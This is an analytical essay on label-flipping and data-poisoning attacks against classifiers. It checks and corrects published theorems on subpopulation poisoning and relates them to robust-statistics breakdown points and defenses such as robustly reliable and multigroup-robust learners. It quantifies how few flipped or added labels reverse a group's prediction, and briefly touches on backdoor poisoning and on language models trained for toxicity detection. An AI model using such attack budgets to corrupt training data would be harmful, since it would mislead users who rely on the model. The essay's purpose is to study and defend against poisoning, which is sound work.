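With more than two possible labels, the adversary only needs to push one rival past the leader. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves this for ensembles, in which separate models, each trained on part of the data, vote on the answer. The minimum number of flips needed to change the winner is the same as the minimum needed to push some other class past the current winner. The same is true of a plain count of labels. If a group had 12 labels "viper", 5 "cobra" and 3 "boa", the adversary could change 4 of the "viper" labels to "cobra", and "cobra" would win by 9 to 8.

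### What the tie does to "probability below one half"

A learner that minimizes 0-1 loss has a choice between two labels only when they are tied, meaning that both produce the same number of mistakes. The adversary creates such a tie in the smallest group by adding the flipped copy, so the probability in the theorem depends entirely on how the learner breaks ties.

If it tosses a fair coin, it returns the same classifier as before with probability exactly 1/2, which is not below 1/2. If it always answers "venomous" in a tie, as a cautious developer might want, then its answer on the 18-to-2 species does not change at all. The probability of getting the same classifier is 1. Such a learner meets every condition in the theorem, so the first part is false as stated. The proof fails at the claim that the adversary has added enough examples to flip the decision. (It also only rules out probabilities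 above 1/2, and so would leave open the case of exactly 1/2 even if that claim were true.)

A weaker statement is still true: for every learner, there is at least one clean data set on which the attack leaves it no better off than a coin toss. The 18-to-2 group and its flipped copy make up the same 40 examples as a 2-to-18 group and its flipped copy. Let q be the probability that the learner answers "venomous" in a tie. After the attack, it keeps its answer with probability q if the clean labels were 18 to 2 in favor of "venomous", and with probability 1 − q if they were 2 to 18. One of these probabilities is at most 1/2.

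The repair needs at most one more example. The adversary adds a − b + 1 examples, all with the minority label. This number is at most m + 1, and so at most n/k + 1. Every learner in the theorem then changes its answer with certainty. If even one clean label in the group disagrees with the others, n/k examples are enough.

The repair requires the clean labels to have a majority. In a group whose clean labels are tied, a learner that tosses a coin has no fixed prediction for the adversary to change. A group with no training examples is also tied, at 0 to 0, and rare groups are often empty. A single example added to an empty group determines its label.

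### The constant in the first theorem

The second part of the theorem also contains an error in its probability. Goemans and Orecchia (2014), in *Chernoff bounds, and some applications*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give the standard form of the inequality. If X is a sum of independent variables that each take the value 0 or 1, and μ is its mean, then for every u > 0

Pr[X ≥ (1 + u)μ] ≤ exp(−u²μ/(2 + u)).

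Jagielski and colleagues write the denominator in the bound as 2u, but it should be 2 + u. They use u = 1, which makes the correct denominator 3 instead of 2. The guaranteed probability is therefore 1 − exp(−γn/3), not 1 − exp(−γn/2). In their example, the correction lowers this probability from 99.3 to 96.4 percent.

It could still be that exp(−γn/2) is correct and merely needs a better proof. To see that it isn't, we can follow the derivation in Goemans and Orecchia's notes. They start from Markov's inequality, by which a variable that is never negative reaches c with probability at most its mean divided by c. They apply it to e^(sX) for some s > 0 rather than to X itself. Because the variables are independent, the mean of e^(sX) is at most exp((e^s − 1)μ). The best choice of s is ln(1 + u), which gives

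Pr[X ≥ (1 + u)μ] ≤ (e^u/(1 + u)^(1+u))^μ.

At u = 1, the right-hand side is (e/4)^μ, or about exp(−0.386μ). The form with 2 + u is slightly looser but easier to use.

For small γ, the factor 0.386 in the exponent is close to the best possible, so 0.5 is too large. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, the group has 100 examples on average, and the probability that it has more than 200 is over a thousand times larger than exp(−50), the theorem's bound.

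The error doesn't invalidate the result in the case with 1,000 examples. The exact probability that the group has 20 or more examples is about 0.3 percent. Whenever it has 19 or fewer, adding 20 examples with the same wrong label reverses its majority. The attack therefore works with a probability of at least 99.7 percent, which is higher than the probability in the theorem because the Chernoff bound is loose for such a small group.

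### The second theorem: flipping labels in any group

Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary who flips existing labels and can pick any group. They also define the learner more loosely, with a tolerance δ for differences within a group. For every training input x, they compare the distribution of the learner's prediction at x with that of its prediction at a random input from the same group, with probabilities taken over the learner's own randomness. The learner is δ-local if, for every x, the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, is at most δ.

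Their theorem covers only δ = 0, which the proof takes to mean that the learner gives the whole group a single label. Gupta and colleagues expect learners with a small δ to behave similarly but do not prove it. Under that condition, and again for learners that minimize 0-1 loss, they state that for every group i the adversary can flip 2γᵢn labels in the group and cause misclassification with probability at least

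1 − exp(−9γᵢn/5).

The learner gives each group its majority label, so if the adversary flips more than half of a group's m labels, the learner mislabels the whole group. The proof must then show that 2γᵢn is more than m/2, or equivalently that m is less than 4γᵢn. Since m is γᵢn on average, the Chernoff bound applies with u = 3, which gives a factor of 3²/(2 + 3) = 9/5 in the exponent. Gupta and colleagues use the correct form of the inequality, so their exponent is right.

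When the clean labels disagree, flipping more than half of them does not always change the learner's answer. Suppose the adversary flips 11 of the 20 labels in the 18-to-2 group, including both "harmless" ones. The group then has 11 "venomous" labels and 9 "harmless" ones, so the learner still answers "venomous". The proof works if the adversary flips majority labels first.

A learner that misclassifies a group can still be right about some of its members. In the noisy model, the two "harmless" labels represent the tenth of the group whose correct label is "harmless". The learner is wrong about that tenth before the attack and about the other nine tenths afterward, so its error within the group rises from 10 to 90 percent.

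### How many flips the second theorem really needs

The budget of 2γᵢn flips is much larger than necessary. It is about twice the number of labels in the group, so it makes sense only as an upper limit that the adversary will never reach. Reversing a group takes at most just over half of its labels, or about γᵢn/2 on average, which is a quarter of the budget.

The rest of the budget is a safety margin in case the group turns out larger than expected. We can choose a smaller margin and see what it costs. A budget of (1 + u)γᵢn/2 flips is enough whenever m is below (1 + u)γᵢn, so it succeeds with probability at least

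1 − exp(−u²γᵢn/(2 + u)).

A species with a weight of 2 percent has 20 photographs on average in a training set of 1,000. The theorem's budget is 40 flips, and the Chernoff bound puts the probability that this falls short at no more than about 2 in 10 quadrillion. The bound is 0.13 percent with 20 flips and 13.5 percent with 15, so half the budget would be enough for almost any purpose. An adversary who can flip labels in the training set can presumably also see them, so they can count the labels and flip exactly as many as they need.

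The first theorem also has a budget of twice the smallest group's expected size, or 2γn, but there the factor of two is a reasonable margin. An adversary who can only add examples needs up to m + 1 of them, so the budget is about twice what they need, compared with about four times for an adversary who flips labels. The first theorem doesn't need the restriction to the smallest group either. Adding a − b + 1 wrongly labeled examples reverses any group, but the smallest one takes the fewest if the clean labels in each group agree.

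An adversary with a larger budget can reverse several groups at once. In an example from Diochnos, the adversary selects parts of the input space, which he calls layers, and flips more than half of the labels in each. A budget slightly larger than ε/2 can give every classifier that ERM might return an error of at least ε. The training set must be large enough to include points from every selected layer, and for the part of the budget above ε/2 to cover chance variation in the layers' sizes.

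### Where recovery becomes impossible for any rule

Both theorems are about learners that take a majority vote, so they don't settle whether a better rule could withstand more flips. If the clean labels in a group all agree, no rule can, and a short counting argument gives the exact limit.

Suppose a group has m examples with the same true label, and the adversary can flip up to t of them. The learner sees v labels "venomous" and m − v labels "harmless". If the species is venomous, the adversary must have flipped the m − v "harmless" labels, which is possible only if m − v ≤ t. If it is harmless, the adversary must have flipped the other v, which is possible only if v ≤ t. Both can be true only if

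m − v ≤ t and v ≤ t,

and adding the two inequalities gives m ≤ 2t.

If the adversary flips t of a group's m labels and t is below m/2, only the majority label is compatible with what the learner sees, so majority vote is right whichever labels are flipped. If t is m/2 (rounded up when m is odd), the adversary can produce a set of labels that is compatible with both possible true labels. In a group of 20, for example, the adversary flips 10 labels at random. By the argument about two possible truths, no rule that relies on this training set alone can then be right more than half the time in both cases. Majority vote therefore withstands as many flips as any rule could.

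The same reasoning applies to added examples. If the adversary adds fewer than m, the correct labels outnumber the added ones and the majority is right. If the adversary adds m, the group has m labels of each kind, and the learner cannot tell which are original. This attack is too small to reverse a majority vote, but it is the smallest that no rule can withstand. For a unanimous group, it is the flipped copy from the first theorem.

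Statisticians use a similar concept, the breakdown point, for estimates of numerical quantities. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives the standard comparison of the mean and the median. One bad observation can move the mean of n numbers by any amount, while the median holds until ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of them are bad. If we code the labels as 0 and 1, the majority label is their median, and for 20 labels the formula gives 10, the number of flips that produces the tie.

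*Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the breakdown point, both from a 1983 paper by Donoho and Huber. One is the smallest fraction of replaced observations that makes an estimate useless, and the other is the smallest fraction of added observations that does so. In the unanimous group of 20 examples, the adversary must corrupt 10 labels under the first version and add 20 examples, for a total of 40, under the second, so both fractions are one half.

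The limit of m/2 holds only if the clean labels agree. Suppose they can disagree, and the learner receives 11 "venomous" labels and 9 "harmless" ones. Two flips could have produced these from 9 "venomous" and 11 "harmless" clean labels, so the learner cannot determine the clean majority even with a guarantee that the adversary flipped at most 2 of the 20 labels. Each flip changes the lead by 2, so the learner can determine the clean majority only if the observed lead is more than twice the number of labels the adversary could have flipped.

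## Which assumptions does the subpopulation result need?

The proofs that flipping most labels in a group reverses the learner's answer rely on the assumptions below.

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| The learner gives every member of a group the same label (consistency) | A reversal affects the whole group |
| That label depends only on the training labels in the group (locality) | Correct labels elsewhere cannot outweigh the flipped ones |
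| The hypothesis class contains every combination of group labels (free labeling) | Relabeling one group causes no mistakes in the others |
| The groups are disjoint, and the learner knows them | The total number of mistakes is a sum with one term per group |
| The learner minimizes 0-1 loss | Each term is smallest at the majority label |
| The adversary knows the groups | It can put all its flips in one group |
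| The learner knows nothing else about the labels | Nothing contradicts the flipped majority |

### Consistency and locality

Gupta and colleagues define a δ-local learner by how similar its predictions are within a group. Setting δ = 0 does not recover the locally dependent learner of Jagielski and colleagues, contrary to Gupta and colleagues' remark, because a learner can make equal predictions within a group while basing them on labels from outside it. A locally dependent learner can also make different predictions within a group.

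Suppose the hypothesis class contains only two rules, "every snake is harmless" and "every snake is venomous", and the learner picks the one that makes fewer mistakes on the training data. Of 1,000 training photographs, 735 show three common harmless species, 245 show a common venomous one, and 20 show a rare harmless one. Since 755 photographs are labeled "harmless" and 245 "venomous", the learner picks "every snake is harmless". The learner is perfectly consistent, so δ = 0, and it minimizes 0-1 loss over its class.

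The adversary now relabels all 20 photographs of the rare species "venomous". The count becomes 735 to 265, and the learner still calls the rare species harmless. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues gives a misclassification probability of 1 − exp(−36) for a group of this size, but for this learner the probability is practically zero. In their proof, they wrongly infer that a consistent learner with the fewest mistakes overall must choose the majority label in each group. Jagielski and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming locality and a learner that selects the best label for each group separately.

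The two-rule learner trades accuracy for stability by misclassifying the common venomous species. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* with a learner that returns the all-negative classifier whatever the data.

The opposite case is a learner that identifies the species in a new photograph and copies the label of the most similar training photograph of that species. This learner is local but may give two members of a species different labels. If each of the 20 training photographs is the closest match for an equal share of the species, each flip makes the learner wrong about another 5 percent of it. Eleven flips then cause an error of 55 percent, whereas a majority vote would have no error after ten flips and an error of 100 percent after eleven.

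### A class that can label each group freely

The two-rule class is an extreme case because its rules cannot treat any two species differently. Most restricted classes protect only some groups.

Suppose an app has 20 photographs of each of five species. The two shortest species are harmless (0) and the three longest are venomous (1), so the true labels, in order of average adult length, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The learner applies ERM to rules of the form "venomous if the species' average adult length exceeds a cut". Because these rules use the species' average, a cut never splits a species, and the learner is consistent. The six distinct rules make the following numbers of training mistakes.

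| Labels the rule gives to the five species | Clean data | 11 flips in the third species | All 20 flipped in the fourth | All 20 flipped in the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 40 | 51 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 20 | 31 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 (true) | 0 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 20 | 9 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 40 | 29 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 60 | 49 | 40 | 40 |

Eleven flips in the third species move the cut, just as they would reverse a majority vote. In the fourth species, 20 flips only produce a tie. In the fifth, 20 flips change nothing, because every other rule makes at least twice as many mistakes as the true one.

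The difference comes from the mistakes that a reversal forces on the learner elsewhere. To call the fourth species harmless, the learner must also call the third one harmless, which contradicts 20 correct labels. Write m for the size of a group whose clean labels all agree, and z for the smallest number of extra mistakes in other groups that the learner must accept in order to reverse it. If the adversary flips t labels in the group, keeping the old label costs t mistakes and reversing it costs m − t + z. The reversal therefore takes

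⌊(m + z)/2⌋ + 1 flips.

For the third, fourth and fifth species, z is 0, 20 and 40, so the formula gives 11, 21 and 31. The last two numbers exceed the 20 labels available in the group. An adversary can still reach 21 by flipping 10 labels in the third species and 11 in the fourth, but the learner then misclassifies both, so the adversary cannot attack the fourth species without collateral damage.

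The formula also shows that the theorem does not need complete freedom. If the class contains the rule that ERM picks on the clean data and a second rule that differs from it only on the targeted group, then z = 0. Flipping just over half the group's labels then reverses ERM's predictions on that group, even if the class leaves out most other combinations.

Gupta and colleagues observe something similar in a synthetic experiment with clusters of points in the plane. They poison one cluster at ρ = 2, or two flipped labels for every clean one. Logistic regression separates the classes with a straight line, which hardly moves, and they attribute this to correctly labeled points in neighboring clusters. A two-layer neural network with 300 nodes bends its boundary around the poisoned cluster. Both models trained on the same poisoned data, so the difference must come from the models.

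*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) uses a related property, "memorization capacity", to measure vulnerability to backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger pattern in inputs. Memorization capacity is roughly the number of extra regions that a hypothesis class can label arbitrarily while still following the true rule on clean data. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, it is at least d − s when the clean data occupy only s dimensions and a margin condition holds.

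### What a restricted class cannot learn

The length rule protects the fifth species only because it allows no exceptions. If the longest snake really is harmless, honest annotators produce exactly the data in the last column of the table, and the learner wrongly calls the species venomous. Doubling the number of photographs of every species doubles every count in that column, so the answer stays the same. Adding photographs of only the fifth species doesn't help either, because with more than 40 of them the learner switches to "every snake is harmless" and gets the third and fourth species wrong.

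The argument about two possible truths fails here because the class contains only one of them. If the class contains the wrong one, the learner can't fit the correct labels, just as it can't fit flipped labels when the class contains the right one.

Balcan and colleagues show exactly how much protection a class can provide. For each prediction, their learner reports the largest corrupted fraction at which that prediction is certain to be correct, assuming that the true rule is in the class. They prove that even the best such learner can guarantee predictions only on inputs where all the rules with few training mistakes agree. In the length example, an adversary with b flips can stop the learner from ruling out a wrong cut if that cut disagrees with the true one on at most 2b photographs. The third species is therefore safe against 9 flips anywhere in the data, the fourth against 19 and the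 fifth against 29. None of these guarantees holds if one of the species is an exception.

### Known groups

A learner that doesn't know which group each input belongs to forms its own groups, and the flipped labels must outnumber the correct labels within those groups.

Suppose the app cannot distinguish the rare venomous species, with 20 photographs, from a venomous look-alike with 40. It treats them as one group of 60, so the adversary would have to flip 31 labels, more than the rare species has. If the look-alike were harmless, the app would call the rare species harmless without any attack. A finer division reduces the number of flips needed to reverse a group. If the app treats adults and juveniles of the rare species as separate groups of 10, six flips reverse the prediction for one group and 12 reverse both.

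In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues train language models to recognize toxic internet comments, and define the groups by topic and true label together, for example "nontoxic, Buddhist". The learner cannot have access to these groups, because a comment's group includes the label the learner has to predict. The theorem can therefore describe such a model only if the model forms similar groups on its own.

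### Disjoint groups

If the groups overlap, the mistakes no longer separate into one independent term per group. Suppose the learner must give all "vipers" the same label and all "desert snakes" the same label. Each group has 20 photographs, and one photograph of a desert viper belongs to both, so the learner must give all 39 photographs the same label. If all the clean labels are "venomous", the adversary needs 20 flips to reverse the learner's label for either group, and those 20 flips reverse it for both.

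The groups used in experiments may also overlap. Gupta and colleagues describe their groups as disjoint combinations of annotations, but their list for the comment data includes both "LGBTQ" and "homosexual, gay or lesbian", which presumably share many comments.

### Majority vote and 0-1 loss

The 0-1 loss treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is questionable for snakes. Suppose the learner counts contradicting a "venomous" label as nine mistakes and contradicting a "harmless" label as one. It then calls a species harmless only if the "harmless" labels outnumber the "venomous" ones by more than nine to one. To make it call a venomous species with 20 photographs harmless, the adversary must flip 19 labels instead of 11. But three flips are enough to make it call a harmless species of the same size venomous. These weights make the more dangerous attack harder and the other easier,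 so the best weights depend on how much harm each mistake does.

Most neural networks instead minimize cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model assigns to each training label. This change alone does not affect the theorem. If the model's probability of "venomous" can be set freely for each group, and v of a group's m labels are "venomous", cross-entropy is smallest when that probability is v/m. Classifying the species as venomous when the probability exceeds one half gives the majority label again.

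A symmetry assumption can also replace the majority vote. Suppose that exchanging the two labels throughout a group always reverses the learner's answer for that group. If a venomous species has 20 photographs, the adversary can flip either the first ten labels or the last ten. Exchanging every label in the group turns one of these data sets into the other, so the learner answers "harmless" on one of them. Ten flips are therefore enough against any learner with this symmetry, however it weighs the labels.

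Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, uses the same device for estimates of location, such as the median. These estimates are equivariant, meaning that shifting every observation by some amount shifts the estimate by the same amount. Suppose the adversary can either raise half the observations by a large number or lower the other half by the same number. The two resulting estimates differ by that number, so at least one of them must be far from the original estimate.

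In the paper that Oja discusses, Davies and Gather (2005), *Breakdown and groups*, the limit of one half on the breakdown point depends on this kind of requirement. Without it, a constant estimate achieves a breakdown point of 1. Symmetry does not always rule out a constant. Davies and Gather point out that in logistic regression, setting every coefficient to zero is compatible with exchanging the labels and never breaks down. The resulting model gives both labels a probability of 50 percent for every input, so exchanging them changes nothing. The symmetry argument for snakes therefore works only if the learner must commit to one of the two labels.

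Oja calls the constant estimate "stupid" and considers definitions of breakdown that would count it as broken. Under one of these, an estimate has broken down when the set of values the adversary can produce no longer depends on the true data. If we apply this definition to the labels of the rare species alone, the two-rule learner has broken down before the adversary flips anything, because those 20 labels don't affect its answer. That seems the better description of a learner that is stable only because it ignores those labels.

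### An adversary who knows the groups

The adversary in both proofs concentrates its changes in one group. In the data set with five species and 100 photographs, 11 flips are enough to defeat a majority vote if they all fall on the same species. If the adversary picks 11 photographs at random, the probability that they all belong to the same species is about 6 in a billion.

The adversary must know which inputs the learner treats alike, and these may differ from the groups a person would recognize. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. They attacked a VGG image network using clusters found with a different network, ResNet-50. In the ten worst-affected clusters, error rose by about 16 percentage points on average, less than with the VGG model's own clusters. Error elsewhere rose by no more than 2 points. The adversary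 therefore does not need to know the learner's exact groups to do some damage.

Increasing the poison from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 2 raised the damage only from 15.6 to 15.9 points. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that the clusters only partly matched the groups the VGG model had formed, so the extra poison kept landing on the same part of each group.

### No prior knowledge of the labels

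Both proofs assume that the learner has no reason to prefer one label before it sees the data. Suppose a zoologist gives a species a 90 percent chance of being venomous because most of its relatives are. If the adversary flips each training label with probability one half, the labels carry no information, but a learner that answers "venomous" is still right with probability 90 percent.

Davies and Gather note the same exception for numerical estimates. If we know the range a quantity must lie in, we can build an estimate that stays within it however much of the data the adversary corrupts.

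A restricted hypothesis class is also a form of prior knowledge. Using the length rule means being completely certain that no species is an exception. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, propose a less rigid version. The guarantees of Balcan and colleagues are weak for flexible classes, because the learner must abstain on any input where two rules that fit the training data perfectly disagree. Blum and Saless therefore allow flexible classes but give each rule a complexity score. For rules on a line, the score can be the number of times the label changes from one end to the other.

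Their learner receives an input and a limit b on the number of corrupted examples. It finds the simplest rule that makes at most b training mistakes and outputs that rule's answer and complexity. It also outputs the complexity of a second rule, the simplest one within the same limit that gives the opposite answer. If the true rule is simpler than the second rule, the answer is correct. If the second rule is no more complex than the first, the learner abstains. In their model the adversary adds examples, but the reasoning also covers flips, because in both cases the true rule makes at most b mistakes on the poisoned data.

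For the five species, we allow every combination of labels and set b = 20. Suppose the adversary relabels the fifth species. The simplest rule within the limit is then the true one, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has one change of label. The simplest rule within the limit that labels the fifth species harmless is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which has two changes. The learner outputs "venomous", with the caveat that this is certain only if the true rule has fewer than two changes. If the adversary relabels the fourth species instead, two rules with one change each fit equally well and disagree about that species, so the learner abstains.

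This is more useful than the plain length rule because the user can see which assumption the answer depends on. A zoologist who knows of a long harmless snake would discount the guarantee for the fifth species. But the training data alone cannot justify a limit on complexity, so somebody has to supply the limit.

Jagielski and colleagues similarly limit their claim to defenses without human input, and they suggest checking the model against carefully annotated data.

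### Learners that are only nearly consistent

For δ above 0, Gupta and colleagues argue only informally that a learner with a small δ still depends heavily on the group as a whole and becomes more vulnerable as δ shrinks. The two-rule learner is a counterexample, since it has δ = 0 and its predictions don't change however many labels are flipped within the rare species. A small δ can make a learner vulnerable only if the learner's predictions also respond to the labels in the group.

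A proof for positive δ would therefore have to show that the flipped labels change the learner's predictions on the group's training examples, and that the change extends to the rest of the group. The definition already ensures the second part for a deterministic learner with δ below one half. Let q be the share of a species that the learner labels "venomous". Its prediction on a training photograph is either 1 (venomous) or 0 (harmless), and the definition requires this number to be within δ of q. If the learner labeled one training photograph of the species venomous and another harmless, q would have to be at least 1 − δ and at most δ, which is impossible. The learner therefore gives the same label to all the training photographs of the species, and to all but a share of at most δ of the species as a whole.

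If the class also allows free labeling, minimizing 0-1 loss makes that common label the majority label. An adversary who reverses the majority then makes the learner misclassify at least a fraction 1 − δ of a species whose true labels all agree. The theorem extends to these learners with a slightly weaker conclusion.

Randomized learners need a separate argument because the definition compares probabilities, not individual predictions. A learner that tosses a fair coin for each input has δ = 0, since every input has the same probability of each label, yet it splits every group. (It does not minimize 0-1 loss, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.)

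For a neural network, the harder task is to show that flipping the labels changes its predictions. A proof would have to show that the flipped labels outweigh the influence of correctly labeled neighbors. In the synthetic experiment, they did not do so for logistic regression. The proof would also have to bound δ for every possible training set, as the definition requires, including sets in which points in the same group have different labels.

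Memorization makes such a bound difficult. Suppose a network reproduces all 20 training labels of a species, 19 "venomous" and one "harmless", and classifies 95 percent of the species as venomous. For the photograph labeled "harmless", its prediction is 0 while q is 0.95, so δ is at least 0.95. Gupta and colleagues cite large networks' tendency to memorize rare examples as a reason to expect local dependence. Under their definition, however, memorizing a label supports that expectation only if the network also applies the label to the rest of the group.

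## How many flipped labels are too many, overall and within one group?

The limits for a single species are counts of flipped labels within that species. A developer is more likely to have an estimate for the whole training set, for example that dishonest annotators could have changed 1 percent of the labels. The damage depends on where the adversary puts those flips, and the worst case for a species is that all of them fall within it.

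### From the whole training set to one group

Suppose a group makes up a share γ of the training set and the adversary has ηn flips. If it spends them all in this group, it changes ηn of the group's γn labels, which is a fraction

η/γ

of the group (or all of it, if η exceeds γ). When the clean labels in a group agree, no rule can recover the true label once half of them are wrong. The group is therefore at risk as soon as

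η ≥ γ/2.

With 100,000 snake photographs and η = 1 percent, the adversary can flip 1,000 labels. That is enough to reverse the majority in any one species with fewer than 2,000 photographs, or to produce a tie in a species with exactly 2,000. A species with 10,000 photographs is safe, because 1,000 flips still leave nine correct labels for every wrong one. An adversary that can only add photographs must add more than the species already has, so 1,000 additions can reverse the majority only in a species with fewer than 1,000 photographs.

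In these formulas, γ is the group's share of the sample. In a sample of 100,000 photographs, a species that makes up 2 percent of the population has 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 44, so its share of the sample will be very close to 2 percent. Small samples are less predictable. In a sample of 1,000, a species that makes up 3 percent of the population has 30 photographs on average, which is enough to withstand 10 flips, but there is about a 2 percent chance that it has 19 or fewer, in which case 10 flips reverse it.

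The same conversion applies when a developer trains on only part of the data. To save computing time, developers sometimes keep just the examples that are hardest for a briefly trained model. Mislabeled examples tend to look hard, so the subset has a higher share of wrong labels than the full data. If 25 percent of the labels are wrong and the developer keeps a quarter of the examples, every label in the subset could be wrong. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) found nearly this result in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. In their main setting, every selection rule based on the size of the loss kept a subset with 77 to 87 percent wrong labels, compared with 25 percent for a random subset.

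### What a bound on overall error implies for a group

ERM keeps the overall error to at most 2η plus a term that shrinks with more data. All of those mistakes may fall in one group, so the bound on the error within a group is 2η/γ. For η = 1 percent and n = 100,000, this gives the following figures.

| Photographs in the group | Share of its labels the adversary can flip (η/γ) | Bound on the error within the group (2η/γ) | Effect on a majority vote |
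|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2% | 4% | None |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% | None |
| 4,000 | 25% | 50% | None |
| 2,000 | 50% | 100% | Tie |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | Reversed |

When γ is 2η or less, the bound is 100 percent and gives no information. The adversary can also produce a tie once γ is that small, so for small groups the bound reflects the adversary's actual power and is not just a loose estimate.

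For larger groups it is too pessimistic about a learner that gives each group a single label. If the true labels in the group of 10,000 agree, such a learner's error on the group is either 0 or 100 percent, and 1,000 flips are too few to change it. The 20 percent in the table matters for a learner that divides the group further, because the adversary could then make it mislabel a cluster of nearly 2,000 photographs, almost a fifth of the group.

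Now suppose all groups have the same weight γ, and the adversary flips half the labels in as many groups as it can afford. Each group costs γ/2, so the budget covers 2η/γ groups. Their total weight is

(2η/γ) × γ = 2η.

If the learner breaks all these ties the wrong way, its overall error is 2η, regardless of group size. This equals the general limit for deterministic classifiers, so learners that label whole groups are no more fragile overall than that limit implies.

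Rounding makes a small difference, because if ties go against the adversary, reversing a majority vote requires flipping more than half of a group's labels. If the 100,000 photographs are spread over 5,000 species with 20 photographs each, reversing one species takes 11 flips and the adversary has enough to reverse 90, for an overall error of 1.8 percent. If every species has a single photograph, each flip reverses one species and the overall error is 1 percent. Very small groups take the fewest flips to reverse, but each flip adds less to the overall error.

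### When flips in one group harm another

The ratio η/γ is the worst case for a group only if the learner's answer there depends solely on the group's own labels. Otherwise, far fewer flips can be enough. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) gives an example in which half of the population has each label and the learner must choose between "always 0" and "always 1". In a sample of 100,000, the counts of the two labels typically differ by about 250, so roughly 130 flips change the learner's answer for every input.

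Suppose a learner calls every snake venomous because that label is slightly more common. If an adversary flips 130 labels in one venomous species, "harmless" becomes the more common label, and the learner calls every snake harmless. Its overall error stays at about 50 percent, but it is now wrong about every other venomous species, even though the adversary didn't change their labels.

Hu and colleagues propose a requirement that rules this out. For each group C on a fixed list, the average prediction may change only as much as the group's own data did. When the adversary only flips labels, the condition is

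|E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x in C)]| ≤ (1/n) × |change in the number of 1-labels in C| + ε,

where p and p′ are the predictions learned from the clean and the poisoned data, and 1(x in C) is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Both sides are measured against the whole population. Dividing by γ turns the tolerance into ε/γ within the group, so the condition does not protect groups lighter than ε.

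A separate majority vote in each group protects every group that the adversary leaves alone. It does not satisfy the condition in a poisoned group, because a single flip near a tie can change the prediction from 0 to 1. A learner that outputs the share of "venomous" labels satisfies the condition. If the adversary flips 11 labels in a species whose 20 labels were all "venomous", the learner's output drops from 100 to 45 percent.

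Separate models become impractical when there are many overlapping groups, so Hu and colleagues correct an existing model instead. Their algorithm finds a group in which the average prediction is too far from the average training label, shifts all the predictions in that group by a small step, and repeats until no such group is left. The corrected model is multiaccurate, which is the fairness condition that Blanc connects to optimal error under label noise. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under a weak condition that excludes trivial learners, any learner meeting their requirement must be multiaccurate.

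They tested the method on American census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They changed random labels of White men from 0 to 1. Logistic regression and a small neural network then made more biased predictions for other groups, such as White women and Black men, whose data were intact. The corrected models stayed close to unbiased for those groups, with similar accuracy. The method does not protect predictions for White men in this way, because it makes their average prediction follow their average label, including the false labels.

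### Why the limit is one half

Statisticians have studied the same question for numerical estimates since the 1960s. In Peter Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from the distribution of interest P with probability 1 − η, and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution Q. The data therefore follow the mixture

(1 − η)P + ηQ.

This is close to malicious noise, except that Q does not depend on the sample. Horváth and colleagues use a related model that corrupts only labels, in which the choice of wrong labels may depend on the data and η is below one half. That limit applies to the whole data set, so most labels in a small group can still be wrong.

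The breakdown point is the fraction of bad data at which the error becomes arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather trace it to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. Huber's model instead fixes the fraction of bad data and leaves the size of the error open. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) connects the two by replacing "arbitrarily large" with a chosen size δ, so that the breakdown point is the smallest fraction η at which the error can reach δ.

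The median tolerates any fraction of bad numbers below one half because, if more than half of the numbers are good, the middle one must lie between the smallest and largest good numbers. With exactly half bad, this is no longer guaranteed, and Oja's argument about shifted observations applies.

The majority label is also a median, but when η is below one half it behaves better than the median of ordinary measurements. Suppose P is a normal distribution and all the bad values are extremely large. The median is then the point below which a fraction 1/(2(1 − η)) of P lies. Its error is 0.14 standard deviations at η = 10 percent, 0.43 at 25 percent, 0.97 at 40 percent and 2.06 at 49 percent. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the squared error for η near one half by a multiple of log(1/(1 − 2η)), which grows without limit, but very slowly, as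 η approaches one half.

When all of a group's clean labels agree, the majority label doesn't drift like this. It stays correct while fewer than half of the labels are flipped and becomes wrong once more than half are. A developer who looks only at the predictions therefore gets no warning as the flipped share rises toward one half, although the label counts would show the increase.

Some robust estimates have breakdown points below one half. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) mentions two generalizations of robust averages to many dimensions that break down at one third. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) reviews estimates that minimize a total loss. Those that give extreme outliers little or no influence generally have a breakdown point below one half. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) extends the limit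 to observations that are themselves probability distributions. The kind of average it considers has a breakdown point of (n + 1)/(2n) for an odd number n of observations, the same as the median of ordinary numbers.

### Groups whose clean labels already disagree

Honest annotators make mistakes, and some groups really are mixed. If a share s of a group's clean labels is in the minority, the adversary only has to supply the rest of the half. The group is then at risk once

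η ≥ γ(1/2 − s).

For 1,000 flips among 100,000 labels, the size at which a group becomes vulnerable rises quickly with s:

| Minority share of the clean labels (s) | Largest group in which 1,000 flips produce a tie |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 25% | 4,000 |
| 40% | 10,000 |
| 45% | 20,000 |

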